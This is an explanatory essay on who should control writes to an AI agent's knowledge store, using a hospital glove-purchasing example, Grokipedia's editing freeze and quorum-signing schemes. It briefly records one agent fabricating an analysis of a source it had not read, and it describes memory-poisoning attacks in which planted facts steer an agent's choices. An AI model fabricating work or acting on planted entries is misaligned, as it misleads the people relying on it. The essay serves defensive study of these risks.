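# Who Holds Write Access to an AI Agent's Knowledge Store

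## The knowledge store, write access and capture

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, such as reading documents, running other software, sending messages and placing orders. The model's weights are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given text, and they usually stay fixed while the agent works. The agent can still learn if its developers give it a **knowledge store**, a body of records outside the weights that the agent retrieves and acts on.

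**Write access** is the power to add, change, retract or suspend entries in an agent's knowledge store. People who hold it can change what the agent does without changing its weights or instructions, so deciding who should hold it is a question of governance as well as engineering. Few ways of sharing write access have been tested on actual agents, so most of the evidence comes from encyclopedias, software repositories and expert bodies, which have long faced similar choices. One party may take over the store, or errors may stay in it too long, and a safeguard against either danger can make the other worse.

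### From entry to action

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system for developers in which a store is a collection of text files. A developer attaches the store when a session begins, and the agent can then open the files with the same tools it uses for any others. The agent's standing instructions include a short note on where to find them. When the agent reads a file, the text enters the model's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next output. When the agent learns something worth keeping, it writes a file of its own, which is available in the next session. The agent can write to the store by default, and a developer who wants it only to read must choose the read-only setting.

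Larger stores need an index. Many systems convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then fetch the entries nearest to the task. Others match keywords or follow links in a graph. *MAP-Graph*, a 2026 proposal for shared memory, points out that a relevance score computed from an entry's text alone cannot show where the entry came from or whether someone has since revoked its source.

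Entries also change while they sit in the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an entry into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. In the store phase, software compresses and merges entries. When it turns a doubtful note into a general lesson, the lesson may come up more often in searches and seem more authoritative than the note did. In one experiment cited in the survey, an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

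### The purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital group runs an agent that buys surgical gloves. Its instruction, which nobody may change, is to buy from the safest supplier. Two firms, Alder and Birch, compete for the order. According to the knowledge store, Alder has passed every inspection and Birch has had two recalls, so the agent buys from Alder. Someone with write access then records in the store that Alder has lost its safety certificate. At the next order, the agent retrieves this entry and buys from Birch. It has followed its instruction exactly, and its weights and goal have not changed.

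Write $K$ for the contents of the store. The agent picks the supplier

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \ \text{safety}(s \mid K),$$

that is, the supplier with the highest safety score given $K$. A fixed goal fixes the rule "take the highest score". It leaves $K$ open, and whoever writes $K$ can, within limits, choose $s^*$.

A store's influence over a capable model is limited, because the model has knowledge of its own, may consult other sources, and may disregard a plainly absurd entry. But developers add stores mostly to supply what the weights lack, such as last month's inspection or this hospital's trouble with a late delivery, and the model is least able to contradict entries on such matters. An attacker can also influence the agent without planting an order. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposal for securing agents' memory, states in its instructions for judging whether an attack has succeeded that poisoning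 usually works through a planted fact or preference from which the agent later infers what to do.

Businesses have already tried something close to the glove case. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, over 60 days, to have AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. The companies were ordinary firms, including a security vendor. The figures are good evidence that firms want this kind of influence but much weaker evidence that they have it, because Microsoft counted attempts rather than sales, and the effect of the attempts varied between assistants and over time.

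### Facts, lessons and procedures

The store may hold a fact ("Birch recalled a batch in March"), a lesson from experience ("suppliers that postpone inspections tend to fail them"), or a procedure ("to rank suppliers, divide recalls by boxes shipped over two years"). The procedure affects the most decisions because it defines "safest" for every later order. If someone changes it to count only recalls ordered by a regulator, Birch, whose recalls were voluntary, may move to the top of the ranking without anyone adding a false statement about either firm.

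*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works bearing on agents with lasting memory, similarly ranks stored skills as more dangerous than stored facts, because an agent weighs a fact against other evidence but carries out a skill, with consequences in the world. The survey adds that current systems rarely mark the difference. They store advisory notes alongside executable procedures, and retrieve and trust both in the same way. Errors are also harder to trace in procedures, since an auditor can compare a written fact with its source, but a single skill may condense several past runs, as Lin and colleagues point out.

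### Private and shared stores

A mistake in a shared store reaches every agent that reads it, while a mistake in one user's private store harms mainly that user. Products already combine shared and private stores. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for individual users that agents can also write to. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a workplace assistant in which all public channels of a workspace use one common store. Each private channel has its own store and can read the common one but not change it.

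Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, name four ways in which shared memory fails:

- Unauthorized leakage: an agent retrieves entries outside its permitted scope, as when a customer-support agent reads billing notes meant for finance.
- Stale propagation: one agent updates a shipping address while another goes on using the old one.
- Contradiction persistence: two incompatible entries both remain retrievable, and an agent that reads both has no principled way to choose.
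- Provenance collapse: nobody can trace an entry to its writer, source or date.

Leakage concerns reading, while the other failures affect whether a correction works. The hospital's agent may hold an old copy of Alder's record, find the false certificate entry beside its correction, or find an entry with no **provenance**, the record of who wrote it, on what evidence, and who approved it. Margalit and colleagues tested their own live service, MemClaw. They traced all 50 test chains of derived entries, each four steps deep, back to the right writers. They also found that an agent could fetch some entries outside its scope by asking for them by identifier, a gap the operator closed during the study. They tested no other service, so the study provides little evidence of how common either result is.

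### The powers inside write access

Write access is a bundle of powers, and an institution can hand them to different people.

| Power | What the holder can do | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Submit a new entry or a change | An inspector reports Birch's recall |
| Approve | Give or refuse consent to a write | The hospital's safety officer admits the report |
| Retract | Remove or replace an entry | The officer deletes the false entry about Alder's certificate |
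| Suspend | Keep an entry from the agent while someone examines it | Birch disputes the recall, and the agent disregards it for a week |
| Change the rules | Decide who holds the other powers, and on what terms | The hospital's directors let suppliers write their own entries |

An **approver** is a person, body or system that must consent to a write before the agent may rely on it. Software designers sometimes make finer distinctions than approval or refusal. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists six possible outcomes for a candidate entry: add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine or reject. A quarantined entry is suspended before it has ever taken effect.

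Retraction and suspension can do harm even though they put nothing false into the store. Removing Alder's inspection record, for example, may make Birch the safest supplier on file. Power over the rules matters for a different reason, which is that its holder can use it to acquire all the other powers.

Claude Tag already divides control over its memory. Anyone in a channel can save or correct a memory by asking the assistant, an administrator can view the underlying files, and Anthropic states that only an owner can edit or delete them directly. Any such store also has a **host**, the party that runs the servers and software it depends on. A host may have no formal say over entries and still be able to alter the files or the program that reads them.

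### How existing systems decide on writes

Commercial assistants save memories either when a user asks them to or unprompted during a conversation, according to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of their privacy risks. Memory is on by default in six of the seven assistants the study names, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Most memory systems in the research literature have no real approval step. Ding and colleagues find that these systems treat the decision to write as "a fixed extraction policy rather than a governed choice". Developers set a rule, typically to extract compact facts from each conversation and merge them with what is already stored, and the software applies it to all input. It keeps information that is salient or compresses well, without checking whether the speaker is entitled to supply it. An inspector's report and a sales email from Birch therefore pass through the same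 filter, and if both contain a clear statement about glove safety, both may become entries.

Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 touch on retrieval and 200 on writing, but only 87 on validation, the stage between writing and use where an entry's source and authority should be checked. Most of those 87 treat validation implicitly, as a filter at retrieval. Only 72 works represent authority, meaning who or what permits an entry to influence an action, and 27 offer any means of rollback. Ding and colleagues present these figures as an overview rather than a complete count, and they cover only publications, so a company may well have approval steps that no paper describes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that few studies address access control, rollback or secure deletion and that shared memory lacks clear access rules, though the two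 surveys probably draw on much the same literature.

There are exceptions. In VerificAgent, one of the defences that Lin and colleagues review, people audit candidate memories before the system commits them. Lin and colleagues also state what a properly authorised write would require. For every entry $m$ in the memory,

$$\text{src}(m) \neq \bot \quad \text{and} \quad \text{auth}_W(\text{src}(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1.$$

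Here $\text{src}(m)$ is the source of entry $m$, and $\bot$ stands for a missing source. Every entry must have a known source. The function $\text{auth}_W$ returns 1 only if the source is authentic, made this write, and had permission under the policy in force at the time of writing, $t_w(m)$.

An entry can meet this condition and still be false, since an authorised inspector can misread a label. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for a separate check on the factual basis of a value before an agent acts on it. The condition also takes the policy as given, and no formula of this sort can determine who should write the policy or who may amend it. One operator, a group of approvers, an editorial board and an open community are competing options.

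### What counts as capture

**Capture** occurs when one party gains lasting control over the store's contents, contrary to the store's purpose. The term comes from the study of regulation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), as quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, defines it as regulation turning "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest toward that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Repetition and intent apply fairly easily to a knowledge store. The public interest is harder to define, and Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that legislators have passed. The equivalent for a store is a written statement of purpose, such as "rank glove suppliers by risk to patients", which people need in order to judge an accusation of capture.

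The Croatian-language Wikipedia is the clearest case of a captured knowledge store. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) recounts how a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020 and slanted it toward the far right. They reverted, blocked and banned editors who objected. Between 2017 and 2020 the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp of the wartime Ustaše regime, called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions accurately described it as a concentration and extermination camp. This was capture because the group held the powers of retraction and exclusion, which kept such articles as they were. Part of the case carries over to agents, since the administrators of any store have those powers. The harm might differ, because a reader of Croatian could compare another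 edition, whereas an agent that reads one store will keep acting on it unless its developers have given it a second source.

A single poisoned entry is less serious than capture. If Birch slips one false statement into the store, the hospital can still retract it and end Birch's influence. The attempts that Microsoft counted were of this kind. Honest error involves no intent to manipulate the store. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey of memory in language models, describes how a workflow that succeeded for the wrong reason can become a reusable skill, which the agent then repeats. With ordinary bias, the entries reflect the contributors' own leanings. Most contributors may work in large hospitals and know only large suppliers, for example. Nobody is directing the result, and a well-supported entry about a small supplier would still be accepted.

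The most telling sign of capture is what happens to corrections. If a store only has errors or bias, good evidence can still change an entry. In a captured store, the controlling party's writes go through and well-founded objections to them do not. If nobody's writes go through although people are still submitting corrections, the store has suffered a **freeze**.

Even this sign calls for caution. Carpenter and Moss argue that observers diagnose capture far too readily. Their example is Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who advised a railroad president in an 1892 letter not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission could be made useful to the railroads. Later writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it proves only that one potentially interested observer expected capture. Similarly, if Birch tops the list and a former Birch manager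 is one of the approvers, the hospital has reason to investigate but has not yet established capture. A store with full provenance would at least let investigators see which writes the manager approved and which he rejected. Researchers who study regulation seldom have such complete evidence.

### Timely correction

**Timely correction** means removing or replacing a wrong entry before the agent does serious harm by acting on it. The time it takes is a sum:

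$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{copies}},$$

the time until someone notices the error, the time until those with the power to correct it do so, and the time until the correction reaches every copy on which an agent relies. A correction is timely if $T$ is shorter than the time to serious harm, which for gloves may be weeks and for a drug dose minutes.

Suppose the hospital's agent orders once a week, and the staff need 20 days to notice the false entry about Alder, 5 days to settle the matter, and 1 day to update every copy. In those 26 days, three or four orders could go to the wrong firm. If the approvers decided in one day instead of five, they would prevent less than one wrong order on average. Halving the detection time would prevent more than twice as many. Rules about approval mostly affect $T_{\text{decide}}$, so they help little if nobody inspects the store.

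The detection delay starts when the entry becomes wrong, which may be long after someone wrote it correctly. Alder's certificate, for example, can lapse without anyone editing the store. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark on this problem, in which agents frequently acted on obsolete memories. Late detection also makes investigation harder. The store that Anthropic documents keeps old versions of an entry for 30 days, and after that guarantees only the recent versions of entries still in use. An investigator who looks into a deleted entry after two months may therefore find no record of who wrote it unless someone has exported the history.

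In MemClaw, a program compares conflicting entries and marks the outdated one as superseded. But Margalit and colleagues found that another program, a filter against near-duplicates, could reject the conflicting entry before any comparison. A correction often looks like the entry it corrects. For example, "Alder's certificate is valid" and "Alder's certificate is not valid" differ by one word. Such a filter could block updates to part of a store without anyone having decided to do so.

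In its stricter write mode, MemClaw made new entries visible to authorised agents almost immediately, so the term for copies can be very small within a single service. It grows when software has already incorporated the wrong entry into summaries, lessons and other stores, because deleting the original does not remove the records derived from it.

### Four arrangements

Four ways of assigning write access recur in practice and in proposals.

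1. One operator decides every write. The operator is usually the host or the firm that deploys the agent, and it may hear proposals from others or leave routine decisions to software, but no write waits for anyone else's consent.
2. Several parties must approve each write under a **quorum**, or k-of-n rule, by which a write takes effect once k of n named approvers consent. For the glove store the approvers might be the hospital, its insurer and a safety regulator, with the consent of any two sufficient.
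3. An **editorial board**, a standing body formally independent of the host, decides what enters the store. The host runs the servers and carries out the board's decisions.
4. Under **open contribution with review**, anyone may propose or make a change, and reviewers accept, reject or revert it. Review may come before the change takes effect or after.

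## One operator decides every write

### The case for a single operator

If an entry lists a sedative dose ten times the safe amount, an agent may act on it within minutes. When one operator runs the store, the pharmacist on duty can delete the entry as soon as they discover it, without a second person's agreement. This can reduce the decision term in the correction time, $T_{\text{decide}}$, almost to zero.

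A single operator is also easy to hold to account. Suppose a false entry about Alder's certificate leads the hospital to buy worse gloves. If the purchasing department decides alone, the directors know whom to question and replace, whereas three approvers could each claim to have relied on the other two. The department also has a reason to take care, since bad gloves harm its own hospital. A software firm that runs one store for 200 hospitals has less reason, because most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients.

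Entries also have to be consistent with each other. One procedure may judge suppliers by recalls per box shipped, while another uses recalls per year. Either rule might work, but an agent that retrieves the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday may switch suppliers without any new evidence. A single operator can choose one rule and rewrite the other entries to match, even when the experts disagree, whereas a group that needs consent may leave both rules in the store, or neither.

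A more sceptical argument is that the host can alter the files regardless of the formal rules, so a board or group of approvers may only obscure who has control. If the operator is also the host, it has both formal and actual control, and customers at least know whom they are trusting.

The drawback is that the operator can capture the store without a takeover. It has lasting control from the first day, and capture begins when it uses that control against the store's purpose. An outsider who wants the same control only has to take over the operator. For example, Birch could buy the software firm that runs the glove store and gain every power over its entries.

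### Human ratification in one running system

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator can exercise this control over memory that several agents share. It defines a selection regime as any process that determines which candidate memories last long enough to shape later behaviour. Under **human-ratified selection**, an operator or some other governing process decides directly whether a candidate enters the shared store. A committee could do this, but in the system the paper reports on, a single operator ratified the agents' principles. The paper also describes three other regimes, which the table applies to the glove store.

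| Regime | What happens to a candidate entry | What it can select for | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | Software saves every plausible note | Ease of use | False entries persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | People write principles, such as "prefer inspection reports to advertisements", and software applies them | Compliance with the principles on a large scale | The principles have gaps, or entries satisfy their wording but not their intent |
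| Automatic | Software keeps a ranking procedure if it predicts past recalls better than the old one | Performance that a test can measure | Procedures come to fit the test instead of the task |
| Human-ratified | The safety officer reads the entry and its evidence, then accepts or refuses it | Judgement, coherence and differences between agents' roles | The officer becomes a bottleneck or favours certain entries |

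Cuadros and colleagues prefer automatic selection where a test can measure the desired quality and feedback comes quickly, and human ratification where no clear measure exists. They do not rank the regimes overall. In the glove store, software could keep a count of late deliveries, while a person might have to judge whether an inspector's unusual report is credible.

They also reduce what the operator has to read by dividing memory into four layers. Each agent has private notes that suit its role, an archive holds background material, and a project layer holds the current state of a task. Only the fourth layer, which holds the shared lessons and decisions that guide several agents, requires evidence and ratification for every entry.

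On 26 April 2026 the system held 12 event records, of which 10 were ratified and 2 were still proposals. It also held 8 active principles, all ratified by the operator. Before governance began, a file of automatically saved memories contained three false entries that were plausible enough to remain until a later audit. Nobody counted how many entries might have been false, so the error rate can't be calculated. The file is now labelled "unselected", though Cuadros and colleagues warn that unselected memories may still affect what agents do.

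Errors continued under governance. One agent fabricated an analysis of a source it had not read. Ratification did not prevent this, but the failure went into the event records and led to a new principle that agents should abstain rather than invent. In another case, review exposed defects in a new version of the system's register of files, and only a revised version passed.

These records show that one person can run such a procedure on a small scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the operator judged. An operator who approved every event and principle without reading it could have produced much the same list, and the clearest recorded refusal concerned the register, not a fact or a lesson. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that they have no controlled comparison with the other regimes, and that an operator may be biased or unable to evaluate an unfamiliar field.

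Cuadros and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on one operator creates a bottleneck. One person can read twenty records in an afternoon, but reviewing 100 candidates a day at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. An operator who falls behind must either approve entries unread or let corrections wait. Adding ratifiers would spread the work, but Cuadros and colleagues regard moving from one ratifier to several as an unsolved problem, especially when the ratifiers disagree or belong to different institutions.

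### Grokipedia's fast decisions

An operator can avoid the bottleneck by delegating decisions to software, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched on 27 October 2025. Grok, xAI's language model, writes the entries and accepts or rejects changes that readers suggest. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) sees the project as a return to an older way of controlling knowledge. Grokipedia comes closest to the hybrid regime, since the owner sets the terms and software applies them. It is therefore good evidence about control by one party, but not about ratification by a person.

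In the first few months of this arrangement, the median suggestion received a decision in roughly three minutes, according to Tow Center for Digital Journalism data cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). In DiResta and Robertson's own dataset, 97% of suggestions were labelled as factual updates, and Grok approved 76.5% of these until late April. The approval rate shows that the store was open to change, but not that the changes were correct.

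### The freeze

Decisions on suggested edits then stopped. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had waited for more than six weeks, and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted a plain fact, that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June. Other readers had proposed the same update from the day after the sale on 12 June and were also still waiting. When Gil (2026) checked the entry on 6 August for *Is Elon Musk's Grokipedia Dead?*, it still described the sale as a future event. The update had been pending for almost eight weeks by then, though such a correction might once have taken minutes.

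DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggestions and found no decision dated within the previous three months. On the entry for ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day they arrived, and had decided none since. Decisions had stopped on the largest political entries, but also on the entry for a second-division football club, so a rule about sensitive topics was an unlikely explanation. To check whether Grok was still revising articles without deciding suggestions, they also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the main text of any page.

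Grokipedia stopped updating even though readers kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week. The freeze seems to have started inside the company, because xAI's own automated editors, the source of more than half of all edit requests, had stopped submitting them in stages between March and mid-April. Klonick, DiResta and Patja (2026) point out in *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* that xAI told users nothing. The company also did not respond to The Verge, and according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, nobody outside it knew whether the project was paused or abandoned.

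By early August, 13,002 suggestions were unresolved. At 216 a week, the fifteen-week freeze would account for only about 3,200 of them. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog was older than the freeze, and Grok had been leaving some suggestions undecided while it decided others in minutes. The median wait doesn't show this because the backlog is less than 6% of the suggestions in the sample, so the median could be three minutes however long the slowest cases took. For an agent, the slowest cases matter a great deal because one of them may concern an entry that causes harm.

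xAI had the power to decide a suggestion in three minutes, and for about five months it decided none. Sole control made both possible. An operator who needs nobody's consent to act also needs nobody's consent to stop, and the speed of its past decisions creates no duty to make the next one. Suppose the hospital's agent had relied on a store in this condition, and an inspector had reported on 25 April that Alder had lost its certificate. The agent would have placed some 22 weekly orders before anyone considered the report.

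### A log that changed afterwards

Each Grokipedia entry has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes. DiResta and Robertson compared these logs with the copy the Tow Center had made between October and January, and found that many suggestions once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. A mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March seems to have caused the change. The log tied each suggestion to the passage the reader had highlighted. When the rewrite removed that passage, the software changed the outcome to "rejected" and added the message "Highlighted section not found".

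The entry for the actress Prunella Scales shows the result. The Tow Center's copy lists ten suggestions from launch week as approved. The live site now marks nine of them as rejected, although their contents appear to be in the article. This looks like a software fault rather than deception, but an investigator with only the live log would reach the wrong conclusion about what Grok had accepted. Cuadros and colleagues propose a rule that would have prevented this, under which a new record supersedes an old one without erasing it and the store preserves who drafted each version, what evidence supported it and who ratified it.

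The Tow Center had taken its data from a site-wide feed of edits, which also disappeared. An archived copy from 12 January shows the feed working, and one from 5 March shows an error page.

### The position since September

Grokipedia began updating again in late September 2026. According to Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti*, a Turkish news report, The Verge tested the queue by suggesting a release date for a video game, and Grokipedia accepted it. A request for a new article on Meta's Muse chatbot went into review. Many entries now carried a note about rechecking all their sources. Grok had checked the Barack Obama entry two days earlier but had not checked the Honolulu entry for about seven months. The company did not explain why updates had stopped or resumed.

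In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that people who had died since April were now listed as dead, and that Andy Burnham was listed as prime minister instead of Mayor of Greater Manchester. Less prominent pages still had many errors. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia gets a scholarly makeover*, by Fear, describes a new version, 0.3, with a redesigned page of recent edits that Grok has vetted.

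The latest detailed check is *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), which Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, published on 2 November. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. A second Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. Adair was well placed to spot these errors, but one biography cannot establish an error rate for six million entries. He credits Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacks, but says its articles are often out of date. He also confirms that the site again shows readers' requests and their outcomes.

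### The owner's influence on the text

Musk launched Grokipedia because he considered Wikipedia too left-leaning. He said Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). The operator announced in advance that it would change the content, and researchers could measure where it had done so.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia entries, 99.8% of the total, within three days of the launch. They cut each entry and its Wikipedia counterpart into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) and converted every passage into an embedding. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the measure of similarity is

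$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Triedman and Mantzarlis matched each passage with its closest counterpart and averaged the scores over the article.

Much of Grokipedia was nearly a copy of Wikipedia. About 56% of entries carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to the Wikipedia versions was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the other entries. Entries on 2,056 topics that Wikipedia classes as controversial averaged 0.73, while the rest averaged 0.82. About 93% of the controversial entries lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all entries. xAI, or Grok on its instructions, had evidently treated contested subjects differently.

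The sources changed as well. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of websites they consider unreliable and blacklist the worst. Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Among Grokipedia's controversial articles, the figure was 21.7%. Grokipedia cited Musk's account on X, his social network, 186 times, compared with 49 times on Wikipedia. It also contained 1,050 links to conversations with Grok. One, cited in support of a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

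On a few topics the new text resembles its owner's opinions. The entry on the British politician Keir Starmer prominently featured criticism of his record as a prosecutor, including a charge Musk himself had made. Columbia Journalism Review found a more direct example. In January 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. Even this may have been an ordinary error, since language models make many false statements that benefit nobody.

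The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference Musk or xAI intended. Triedman and Mantzarlis had no access to Grok's instructions, and a model may pick up a slant from its training data without anyone asking for it. A low similarity score shows only that two texts differ, so a longer, better article would also score low. Grok rewrote Wikipedia's highest-rated articles more heavily than its lower-rated ones, so part of the gap on controversial topics may reflect the articles' quality or prominence. The source ratings leave out most of the citations on both sites, and one of the two lists of ratings reflects the standards of Wikipedia's editors. Triedman discloses part-time work for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation, but carried out the study independently of that work.

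The measure can also miss the changes that would matter most to an agent. An operator could reverse an agent's choice of supplier by inserting a single "not" in the entry on Alder's certificate, and the similarity score would hardly move. To detect such a change, someone has to check the claims. PolitiFact checked a sample of entries and found that where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia, the new material lacked references, had citations that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Indicator, a publication that Mantzarlis co-founded, concludes that Grokipedia rewrote a smaller group of sensitive entries to highlight a particular narrative. That is a reasonable reading of the examples, but the similarity scores alone do not prove it.

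Whether any of this amounts to capture depends on the store's purpose. If Grokipedia exists to present its owner's views, a slant toward them is not capture. But Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and a slant that persisted despite good evidence against it would break that promise.

### Can anything bind the operator?

A customer can protect itself from a single operator with a contract, audits, a published log, and the option to leave if the service gets worse, but each of these works only under certain conditions. A defender of the arrangement can reasonably reply that Grokipedia was a free website whose owner owed its readers little, whereas a hospital would insist on all of these protections. Firms entrust payroll and medical records to single suppliers on such terms.

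A contract can turn the power to correct into a duty, for instance by requiring the operator to decide every safety report within 24 hours. Its deterrent effect depends on how soon the customer notices a breach. Suppose the operator saves an amount $c$ for each week that it leaves the queue unattended, and the hospital has a probability $q$ of discovering this in any given week. The stoppage then lasts $1/q$ weeks on average, and a single penalty $F$ outweighs the saving only if

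$$F > \frac{c}{q}.$$

If the saving is $2,000 a week and the hospital always notices within a week, any penalty above $2,000 is enough. If discovery takes 15 weeks on average, the penalty must exceed $30,000. Fifteen weeks is about the time between Grokipedia's last decisions and DiResta and Robertson's article. Even a large penalty comes after the agent has acted on the wrong entry, and it does little to deter an operator that is going out of business.

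Audits reveal failures sooner. DiResta and Robertson in effect audited Grokipedia without the company's help, and their test with the SpaceX share sale would be easy to repeat. A hospital could submit one true, easily checked correction every week and measure how long the operator takes to decide on it. Expiry dates on entries would also expose a freeze. But an audit doesn't fix the failure it finds. Grokipedia started up again about seven weeks after the article appeared, but the company never explained why, so nobody can tell whether the publicity contributed.

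Auditors can use published logs as evidence only if the operator cannot rewrite them. Grokipedia's log was public throughout, but it became inaccurate, and outsiders could prove this only because the Tow Center had kept a copy. A hospital should receive every log record as the operator creates it and store it on servers that the operator does not control. The hospital can then see what the operator decided, but not why, and it cannot see corrections that the operator never logged.

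Conditions favored competition in Grokipedia's case, since Wikipedia is free, covers the same subjects and was up to date. Yet DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate that the frozen site still had 6.7 million visits in June, the second full month of the freeze. Without comparable figures for earlier months, it is unclear how many readers left. The title of Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) is slightly exaggerated, because regular contributors had been complaining on Reddit and X for weeks. But most readers look up a page once and cannot tell that it has stopped changing. An agent that reads only one store is in a similar position, and a hospital that has built its purchasing around one store cannot switch as easily as a reader can open another website.

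None of these remedies lets anyone but the operator make the overdue correction. A stronger contract could let the hospital's safety officer suspend an entry whenever the operator misses its deadline. The hospital could then protect its patients during a freeze, but the operator would no longer decide every write.

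## Several parties must approve each write

A hospital that can suspend an entry when the operator misses a deadline already holds a small share of the write access. A quorum goes further by requiring several parties to approve every write. Suppose five parties govern the glove store: the hospital, its insurer, the safety regulator, a testing laboratory and a nurses' union. It takes three of them to admit, change or remove an entry. Birch could buy the software firm that hosts the store without gaining a vote, and bribing someone at the laboratory would gain it only one of the three it needs.

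The rule also limits the damage when an approver does nothing. Grokipedia froze because one company made all the decisions and then stopped making them. In the glove store, if two approvers went bankrupt or lost interest, the other three could still delete the false entry about Alder. The rule also lets parties that distrust each other share a store. The insurer and the union may disagree about how much the hospital should spend on gloves, but neither can change the store without persuading at least two others.

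### From proposal to signed entry

An inspector who wants to record Birch's recall submits the exact text of the entry and the evidence for it. Software computes a digest of the text, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each approver then checks the proposal separately. The regulator might look up its own recall notices, and the laboratory might test a box from the batch.

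To approve an entry, an approver signs the digest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that this private key signed this text. Each copy of the entry includes the signature, so it remains valid evidence on any server. A tally of votes in the host's database would be weaker evidence, because the host could edit it.

The hospital has to check the signatures on its own servers before any entry enters the model's context. A program counts the valid signatures on each entry, at most one per approver, and discards entries with fewer than three. The program should be separate from the language model, since a planted entry might contain text that leads the model to skip the check. The host can still store other entries, but the agent will rely only on those signed by at least three approvers.

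Retraction follows the same steps. Three approvers sign a statement that the entry about Alder no longer holds, and the hospital's program has to receive that statement. But the old entry still carries three valid signatures, so signatures alone can't stop a host from withholding the retraction to keep the entry in use.

### The numbers needed to capture and to block

When a write needs approval from $k$ of $n$ approvers, someone who controls $k$ of them can pass any write until the others find out and replace those approvers. To block every write, someone needs to control $n-k+1$ approvers, which leaves at most $k-1$ to consent. Under a three-of-five rule, passing and blocking each require three approvers. Under a five-of-five rule, passing a write requires all five, but one is enough to block it.

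Suppose an attacker compromises each approver with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of compromised approvers, $X$, follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of capture is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ approvers out of $n$. With $n=5$, $k=3$ and $p=0.1$, the terms for three, four and five compromised approvers are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.0086. If compromised approvers can also refuse writes, replacing $k$ with $n-k+1$ gives the probability that they can block one.

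| Approvals required (of five) | Probability of capture | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The blocking column lists the same probabilities as the capture column in reverse order, so a stricter rule lowers the risk of capture but raises the risk of a freeze. Adding approvers can reduce both risks. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, each probability falls to about 0.0009, but this requires nine parties willing to read proposals.

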